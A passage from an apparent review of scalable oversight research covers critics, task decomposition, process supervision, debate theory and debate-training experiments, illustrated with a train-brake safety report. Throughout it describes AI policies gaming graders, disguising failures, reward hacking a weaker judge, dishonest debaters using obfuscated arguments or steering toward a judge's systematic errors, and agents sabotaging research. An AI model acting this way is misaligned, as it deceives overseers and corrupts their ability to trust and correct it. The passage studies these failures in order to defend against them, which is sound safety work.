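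The measured effects are smaller than the one in this example. If the pass rate for disguised failures fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, as it did for wrong answers in the three successful pairings, the advantage would still be 0.24 to 0.26. Those wrong answers also came from models not trained to fool the judge.

To tell whether a critic works, a developer has to measure how often good work passes as well as how often disguised failures do. Random objections would lower the pass rate for disguised failures, but they would also fail some good work and so weaken the incentive to do it, as a stricter grader would.

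A critic can also make honesty less rewarding by repeating flaws that a report already admits. If this lowers the pass rate for admitted failures from 10% to zero, the advantage in the first example rises from 0.12 to 0.18. Developers can avoid this by giving the critic no credit for flaws that the report clearly discloses.

All these figures describe a policy that doesn't adapt. During training, a policy can learn to exploit a fixed critic's blind spots just as it learns to exploit a grader's, so the critic has to keep training too, as critics do in some of the debate experiments covered later. A critic built from the same model as the policy could probably recognise many of the policy's flaws, but its training has to reward it for pointing them out.

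## Can a hard task be divided into parts that people can check?

Dividing work into separate claims can make it much easier to check, and AI judges grade some long research submissions more accurately when the work is divided like this. But someone still has to choose the parts, settle the disputed ones and combine the answers, and researchers have hardly tested those steps on real research.

Suppose a policy writes a 100-page report concluding that a new braking system for trains is safe, based on ten simulation studies. The report makes 50 important claims, one of which is false, and the overseer has time to check ten. If the overseer picks ten at random, there is an 80% chance of missing the false one. A critic might point to it, or the overseer could have all 50 checked by giving each claim to a separate grader. Some claims are still too big, such as "study 4 supports the conclusion",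 so the overseer divides them again. One of the smaller claims is that study 4 reports every run in its log, which a grader can check in minutes.

### Two procedures from 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a procedure called iterated amplification. For the train report, it would work like this:

1. A person starts with the question "Does this report justify its conclusion?" and writes smaller questions that would help answer it.
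2. Copies of a model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person reads their answers and gives an overall answer.
4. The model trains to give that overall answer directly, without dividing the question.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only simple questions, and the model learns to answer those. With its help, the person can then answer slightly harder ones. The only standard for a right answer is how the person divides questions and weighs the replies. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they do this.

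Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five toy problems, with a program in place of the person. One problem resembles finding where a card ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. To find its position after 20 shuffles, the program asks where ten shuffles take it, and where ten more take it from there. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, depending on the problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers say the experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

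*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related procedure, recursive reward modelling, in which the helpers assist with grading. A person first trains simple helpers, such as one that compares reports with logs and one that checks statistics, by grading their work unaided. With their help, the person then grades whole reports. A reward model learns from those grades, and the policy trains against it. The finished policy can then help the person grade something harder, such as a research programme with many reports.

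Each assistant's task has to be simpler than the task it helps to grade. The parts also have to cover the whole task, because training can push any ungraded aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. For example, in the rubric experiments described earlier, Mahmoud's policy met more of the listed criteria while its answers became less accurate and less relevant. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a division and another to point out what the division omits.

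They left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate. Suppose the train report passes only if all 50 claims pass, and graders wrongly reject 2% of true claims. If these mistakes are independent, only 36% of reports whose claims are all true will pass. A majority vote of three graders on each claim raises that to 94%, but only if the three graders' mistakes are also independent of each other.

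### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple way to divide a task, using novels averaging over 100,000 words. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at once. It summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Human graders compared each summary only with the text it was made from. Reading the entire book for every judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

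For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores, but on average they were much better than the models'. Whole-book summaries scored well below summaries of individual parts, as one would expect if mistakes at each level carry over to the next.

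Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that better summaries of each part might not fix. A book may build a theme, such as growing resentment, through details that are each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. In the train report, each of the ten studies might make one slightly generous assumption about stopping distances. An overseer who reads ten good summaries could miss that the assumptions all err in the same direction.

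Modern models can read much more text at once, so missing context is less of a problem, but this doesn't help an overseer who still reads only the summaries.

### Grading the reasoning, step by step

A grader can judge each step the policy took to produce the report, instead of dividing the finished report. This is called process supervision, whereas outcome supervision grades only the final result. For the train report, the steps would include choosing the simulator, running each test and deciding which runs to leave out.

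Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested process supervision in mathematics. Their training data contained about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. The labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first mistake. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and the score for a solution was the product of these probabilities:

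score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

One step with a probability of 0.1 therefore pulls an otherwise certain solution down to 0.1.

A separate model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the step-level reward model chose the one it rated highest. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, its choice was correct for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison that trained both kinds on the same solutions. The large step-level reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and step labels again worked better.

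*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had found little difference between the two methods on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier experiment used too few step labels to show the benefit. Mathematics may also understate the benefit, because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so grading answers already discourages wrong steps. In research, a wrong step can make it easier to reach the conclusion the grader wants, for example when a policy drops the runs in which the train stopped too late.

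This evidence comes from a setting very different from training on research reports. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose between solutions, so no policy could learn its weaknesses. Their labellers also knew the final answers, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. A grader who judges only the steps taken may not notice that an important step, such as a test on wet rails, is missing.

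Some later methods label steps automatically. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four that use random sampling. Typically, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and a program counts how often the final answer is right. This requires a known answer, so it doesn't help with work that can't be checked. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model judged its own steps and became better at mathematics over several rounds of training. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether process supervision will carry over to fields such as medicine, law and biology, where errors are less clear-cut.

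### How many claims should one judge check?

*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on research. AI judges assessed attempts to replicate published research against long lists of criteria that experts had already graded. In one condition, a judge assessed every criterion in a single call to the model. In another, separate calls to the same model each assessed a small group of criteria. A third condition used a single call with as much computing as all the separate calls together. The paper repeats the comparison on legal documents and reports of clinical trials.

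The table gives the judge's agreement with the experts, again as a kappa score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Work and judge | One call | One call, full budget | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication, Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Legal work, Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clinical trials, Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

More computation did little to help a judge with too many criteria. When the researchers had overloaded judges list the criteria they had checked, the judges reported leaving 73% to 84% unchecked. On the replications, dividing the task also let a weaker judge, Sonnet 4.6, do better than Opus 4.6 did in an ordinary single call (0.75 against 0.68).

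Grading criteria in groups worked better than grading them one at a time. In one comparison, groups of 32 criteria gave a kappa of 0.86, while one criterion per call gave 0.73 and used about 23 times as many input tokens. Dividing the task didn't help when stronger judges graded the clinical trials, which had only 22 questions each, or when a judge could check each item by reading it, as with a batch of 64 code changes. Division generally made judges harder to mislead with a flattering presentation, but not with arguments tailored to each criterion.

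This is good evidence that a long list of claims can overload a judge. But it doesn't test the harder parts of dividing a task, because the criteria already existed and every call included the whole submission. The kappa scores also measure agreement on individual criteria, not on whether the research as a whole succeeded.

### Parts that experts still dispute

Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods depend on a person being able to judge every part correctly. Fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise will often have parts that experts disagree about, such as how much we can learn about the main question from a particular experiment.

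For the train report, one such part is whether the simulator is realistic enough. An overseer can divide this into separate questions about whether the simulator includes wet rails, worn brakes and heavy loads, and each answer helps. But no simulator includes everything, so someone still has to decide which omissions matter, and two good engineers may disagree about that.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes saving human effort by having models handle the parts they are confident about and people handle the rest. This gives people more time for disputed parts but doesn't settle them, and it relies on the models not being confidently wrong.

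*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision by expertise instead of dividing the task. A specialist who can't identify the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. A brake engineer could reject the train report's account of brake wear without being able to judge its statistics. These verdicts are easier to get but contain less information, since ruling out one of ten possible answers still leaves nine.

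### Ten studies and one simulator

The second objection from Bowkis and colleagues is that, even if graders judge every part correctly, existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain findings that could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each of the ten train studies reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the braking system is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One "safe" report favours safety by 3 to 1. If all ten report "safe" and their errors are independent, together they favour safety by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

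But all ten studies used the same simulator. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it leaves out something essential, in which case every study reports "safe" regardless of the truth. The probability of ten "safe" reports is then

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.479 if the system is safe
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.200 if it is not

The ten studies now favour safety by only about 2.4 to 1. An overseer who began with even odds should still think there is a 29% chance that the system is unsafe. If the overseer treated the studies as independent, they would put that chance at about 1 in 59,000.

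More simulations would not help. With these numbers, three unanimous studies favour safety by 3.5 to 1, and ten favour it by less. Even a safe system should occasionally fail a working test, so a long run of perfect results increasingly suggests that the simulator is broken. Checking the simulator against real trains would help much more. If that reduced the chance of a shared failure from 20% to 1%, the same ten studies would favour safety by about 35 to 1.

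A shared simulator is easy to spot, but other connections may not be. Bowkis and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with safety assessments built from AI research, point out that AI systems may share weights and training data, while human reviewers may share biases. One tool they mention is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which claims depend on which others and how strongly. It can include only connections that somebody has thought of. An overseer could instead rely on a few key studies, which are easier to combine, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

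### Are the parts of research easier to judge?

Bowkis and colleagues accept that division is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, even if some parts remain difficult. Christiano and colleagues similarly say that the helpers in their method don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies of a model do even 10% better than one copy, their answers can improve the next version. They note that organisations of people often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests.

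This answers the first objection reasonably well, because it is better to have experts argue about one assumption than about 100 pages. It answers the second less well, because an overseer can grade ten studies accurately without knowing how likely they are to fail together.

For research, the rise in agreement from 0.60 to 0.79 on replications supports the reply, as does Goel's experiment, in which experts usually preferred research plans from a model trained on ten criteria per goal. But in both cases the research had already been published, which makes it much easier to say what a good attempt should contain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully divided. Debate, the next method, examines only one branch of the division, which saves work but could make a weakness shared by several branches harder to see.

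Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test this on research. One team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. To test the second objection, the first team could hide one false assumption that all the papers share and leave everything else correct.

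## Why might debate reward honesty, and where does the theory break?

Debate is a training game in which two copies of a model argue before a judge, and each earns reward by exposing the other's mistakes. In theory it makes honesty the winning strategy, even on questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The proofs assume that a debater can find the mistake in a false argument and that the judge will recognise it, but both assumptions can fail on long or fuzzy work.

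### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum. Both debaters can run on the same weights, which keeps them evenly matched.

Debaters choose their own answers, and both may give the same one. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge now only has to settle the passport question. If Alice switched to Hawaii instead, she would lose for abandoning Alaska.

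The judge hears only one of thousands of possible lines of argument, but that line is evidence about the others because each debater chose the strongest move available. Similarly, a novice who can count the score in Go can learn which of two players is better by watching one match.

All this depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a liar can expect to lose, so the pass rate for disguised failures (g in the earlier model) falls towards zero and gaming has no reward advantage. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

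Winning a debate shows that a claim is true, not that the work succeeded. A policy can truthfully say "I failed", so the developer still has to give it a separate reason to prefer success. Admissions of ignorance raise a similar problem, since "nobody can know" would win every debate if the judge always rewarded it. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward such admissions only when the debater can show that the ignorance is justified.

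### One false figure in a hundred pages

We can illustrate the game with the 100-page report on train brakes from the previous section. Suppose a safety standard allows at most four overruns in 1,024 simulated stops, and the report lists four when there were five. Everything else in the report is true. Alice defends the report, and Bob, who has examined the logs, says the overrun count is wrong.

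Alice has to split her figure. She says there were two overruns in the first 512 stops and two in the rest, when the true numbers are two and three. Bob disputes the second number, so Alice splits her count for that half in the same way. After ten splits only one stop is left, and Alice says the train stopped in time. The judge opens the log and sees that it didn't.

The judge has checked ten small sums and one log, and doesn't need to know anything about brakes. Alice can't hide the missing overrun by moving it around, because her numbers must add up at every level, so at least one half is always wrong. If the report had been correct, Bob would have lost, because the last log would have matched Alice's number whichever halves he disputed. However, the logs have to be genuine, and debate can't settle a dispute about evidence that the judge can never see.

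This example adapts one by Irving and colleagues, in which the debaters count prime numbers. It works so well because addition is an uncontroversial way to combine the parts. Irving and colleagues are less sure about questions that require weighing several kinds of evidence. Alice could summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of her summary, but the researchers don't know whether this gives the right answer in general.

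### How much can a limited judge decide?

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs twice as long for each extra symbol, so it soon becomes impractical for long questions.

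How much such a judge can decide depends on who helps:

- Alone, it can solve the problems in a class called P.
- If one model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. A huge Sudoku is an example, since a finished grid is easy to check.
- If two debaters play perfectly, and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, they can solve the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

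Let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice after question q and statements x₀, x₁ and so on. Alice can force a win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement she can make such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement she can make, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Longer debates can express harder problems because each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every". PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

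The theorem suggests that a weak judge need not limit what a model can learn to do honestly. But perfect play may take unlimited computing power, and the judge in the proof never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

A real debater could also exploit vague wording, for example by using "overrun" to mean one thing early in the debate and another later. Cross-examination makes this harder because Bob can question a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the later exchange, and the judge can compare its answers with hers. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

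### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with so many steps that neither side can tell which step is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) summarises such an argument as one that takes little computation to produce and far too much to refute.

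For example, let N be the product of two secret prime numbers, each 300 digits long. Quick tests can show that N is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose the judge doesn't know these tests and can only check whether one number divides another. Alice claims that N is prime, arguing that nothing between 2 and the square root of N divides it. She splits that range in half, then in half again, as in the train debate.

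Bob knows that Alice is wrong. To prove it, he has to choose correctly about a thousand times in a row which half contains the divisor, which amounts to factoring N. No published method can do this in practice for a number that long, and if he guesses, his chance of success is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, but she can win the debate without knowing.

Bob can honestly say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns nothing from this claim. If the judge sides with Alice in such cases, liars win by making their arguments long, but if the judge sides with Bob, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already warned that a losing debater might complicate the game on purpose.

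This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, because Bob could factor N if he had unlimited computing power. But real debaters have limited computing power, so refuting a lie can be much harder for them than telling it.

Irving and colleagues had noticed a related difficulty with simulations involving chance. Alice can choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The writer of a research report can do much the same with judgement calls, such as the slightly generous assumptions in the train studies, and Bob may be unable to show that any one of them is wrong.

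### Making the argument short enough to rerun

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a fix that limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. They treat a task as a computation that occasionally needs a person's judgement. One debater writes out every step, the other points to one that doesn't follow, and the judge checks that step.

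An honest Bob can run the same computation and look for the first line where Alice's version differs. He wins even if Alice has far more computing power, because that power can't make an incorrect line correct. Training also needs few human judgements, since the debaters predict what people would say and a person answers only the questions that reach the judge.

The method assumes that the honest debater can run the whole computation. If every claim splits into 99 smaller claims, three levels of splitting produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues point out that the judge would have to check only one of these, but the debaters would still have to work through them all. The method therefore suits a data analysis with fixed steps much better than a conclusion that a model reached by intuition and justified afterwards.

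### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what Bob has to do:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

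Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are considering 1,000 claims, and Bob knows that one is false but not which one. He can give each claim a 99.9% probability of being true, and Alice gains nothing by disputing his estimates unless she knows more than he does. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent.

The main condition is *stability*, which means small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its claims to be true fails this condition, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 100% changes the conclusion from false to true. Alice's argument about N also fails it.

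Li and colleagues found a simpler game for the same class of problems. They imagine an AI agent defending a social-science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The debaters, Alice and Bob, agree beforehand that the assumption is justified if most papers in the field are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 qualify. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not qualify, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says only 50 qualify, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

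In general, we can measure sensitivity by giving each smaller claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all the claims that meets this condition. It is about 4 when Alice relies on 66 papers, 50 when she relies on 50 papers, and n for a chain of n claims that must all be true. If Bob picks claims with probabilities proportional to their weights, he catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, or at least 1/ρᵈ over d levels.

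With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. About 190 repetitions would catch it with 95% probability, which is far less work than checking 970,299 claims. An honest debater also has a stronger guarantee than in the prover-estimator game. Honest play wins on each individual question, except for a small chance that Bob's sampling misses the lie, and it is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In the prover-estimator game, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

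Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρᵈ, so no rules can do much better. An honest Alice may be unable to defend a true claim that has only sensitive arguments in its favour, such as a theorem whose proof has 1,000 necessary steps. She must also be able to answer every smaller question correctly, and everyone must agree beforehand on how the answers combine. In fuzzy research, experts may disagree about whether counting papers is the right test.

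A 1 in 64 chance of detection also creates only a weak incentive for honesty in training. If a success earns 1 and an admitted failure earns 0.1 on average, as in the earlier model, a disguised failure that passes 63 times out of 64 earns 0.98. Removing that advantage with a single debate would require a penalty of about 57 for each detected lie. But if the judge wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, that penalty would leave honest successes earning −0.16 on average, so repeating the debate is safer than raising the penalty.

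### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate a judge has to read. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge must read to decide correctly.

For a computation made of s simple logic steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step Bob named, and three more for that step's result and its two inputs.

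They show that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length, n. They give a figure of around 20 for a question of a million bits, but this is the minimum when every bit of the question matters. If checking the debate took n³ logic steps, their formula would give about 63. That is still small, but most of these bits only identify where the judge should look, so they don't correspond to 63 human judgements. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

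Reading so little has a drawback, because the result may depend on a single small judgement.

### When the judge is wrong

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal work on debate usually treats the human's answers as correct by definition. But real judges make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

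A low average error rate may not be enough. In the train example, suppose the judge misreads only the ten logs that record distances in feet, about 1% of the total. The judge would judge about 99% of randomly chosen stops correctly. But a dishonest Bob attacking a true report could win every debate by steering it towards one of those ten logs.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed this problem in a 2026 paper on "judge hacking". According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the three researchers showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a protocol must withstand the worst claims a debater can reach, not just typical ones. They suggest using juries, provided the jurors are diverse.

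If five jurors each misread a different ten logs, a majority reads every log correctly and Bob has nothing to exploit. As with the panels of AI judges discussed earlier, shared mistakes weaken this protection, and *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. When each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and their errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

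ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With ε = 0.2 and five judges, the variance is 0.032 if the judges err independently. If they always err together, it is 0.16, the same as for one judge. Voudouris and colleagues leave open whether jurors should discuss the case, whether confident jurors' votes should count for more, and whether to mix people with AI judges.

Stable arguments also tolerate some errors by the judge. If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, a majority still supports it even if up to 16 of those 66 turn out not to. If all the papers share a flaw, such as a faulty simulator, the judge could easily catch it by checking any one of them, but only if the judge knows that the simulator is faulty.

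*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explores protocols that still work when people give wrong answers to a small fraction ε of questions. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. This objection is strongest for fuzzy tasks, where g is hard to measure for the same reason.

Training would also push debaters to find the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that current models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

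### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Developers would use debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument has four premises, and fuzzy work threatens all of them to some degree.

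| Premise | How a fuzzy task threatens it |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Developers can count wins, but may not know about a better argument that neither debater tried |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | The argument may be too sensitive, or the judge may share the agent's mistake |
| The agent stays honest in use, because training continues | Further training relies on the same fallible judge |
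| The use can tolerate some errors | Errors that all lean the same way can add up to a false conclusion |

The first premise could also fail if the agent deliberately avoided certain arguments, so that training never reinforced them. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post on their proposal, Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping Alice fixed while training Bob to beat her. Bob might then find flaws that two equally reluctant debaters would ignore. But he still earns reward only for flaws the judge accepts, so on fuzzy work he might instead learn to make persuasive false objections.

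The second premise is the most vulnerable because it needs both a debater who can expose the lie and a judge who then decides correctly. Irving notes that the safety case identifies systematic human error as a weak point. Part of this premise can be tested on tasks with known answers. Elasky and colleagues tested the judge's verdicts this way, but not whether training on those verdicts makes a model honest.

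## What happened when debate was tested and used in training?

In the most thorough experiment so far, training with debate largely kept a model from learning to fool a weaker AI judge. It also made the model slightly better at its task, which was mathematics with answers the researchers could check. The method worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Most earlier experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge choose between two answers. It usually did when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

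### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most of the early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and the arguments did not help. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments by professional writers. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could look at the story. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and some quotations from it, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

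Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Nineteen people, including 12 members of a university debate team, acted as debaters and judges. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. If a judge ended the debate after t extra rounds and gave the right answer a probability of p, the judge's score was

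log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who was 80% sure of the right answer scored −0.32, and one who was 90% sure scored −0.15. Each extra round lowered the score by 0.05.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. As the experts improve, the first problem should become less common and the second more common. However, debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving.

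The two teams used different baselines. Parrish's judges could look up the evidence, while Michael's judges had to guess when they had no expert. The 84% result therefore shows that debate can give judges evidence they lack, but not that it helps people reason about evidence they already have.

Studies with AI debaters found a similar pattern, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid the text from the judge and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were made more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks without a hidden text. On these, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Elasky and colleagues found a similar limit for single critiques,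 which helped only sufficiently capable judges.

A debater can use a quotation to supply a fact the judge lacks, but a quotation may not settle the dispute if the judge has the facts and doesn't know what follows from them. In the failed experiment from earlier sections, a debater could quote the log to show the judge the unreported runs. Whether the train brake simulator is realistic enough is a harder question, and both debaters could quote the same manual.

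Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters had produced no significant improvement. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give right answers when it can choose which answer to defend.

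### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. Each round of training worked like this:

1. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. In this role it was the *generator*.
2. The same policy then acted as the critic. It read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
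3. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided whether the solution's final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
4. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favoured the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updated the policy in both roles. The judge never changed.

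In actual use, developers would keep only the generator's first answer. The critic's job is to make the reward more accurate during training.

The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training. For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy in two other ways. In the judge-only baseline, the same judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit for the method. The researchers otherwise used the correct answers only to measure the results.

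They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the counts of right and wrong answers the judge approves, and TN and FN are the counts of wrong and right answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.69. If the policy then learns to write more convincingly without getting more answers right, the judge might approve 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.92, but the MCC falls to 0.29. The researchers treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

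| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| Checked answers | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

Debate raised the peak by 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, or about 45% of the possible gain. The gain is small and comes from only a few training runs (three for the baseline, four for debate and one for checked answers). The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

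More importantly, with the judge alone, reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. A developer who could check the answers would stop training at the peak, but on work that nobody can check, the developer would not know when accuracy had peaked. Under debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the policy kept its accuracy, so it mattered much less when training stopped.

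### What the model learned without a critic

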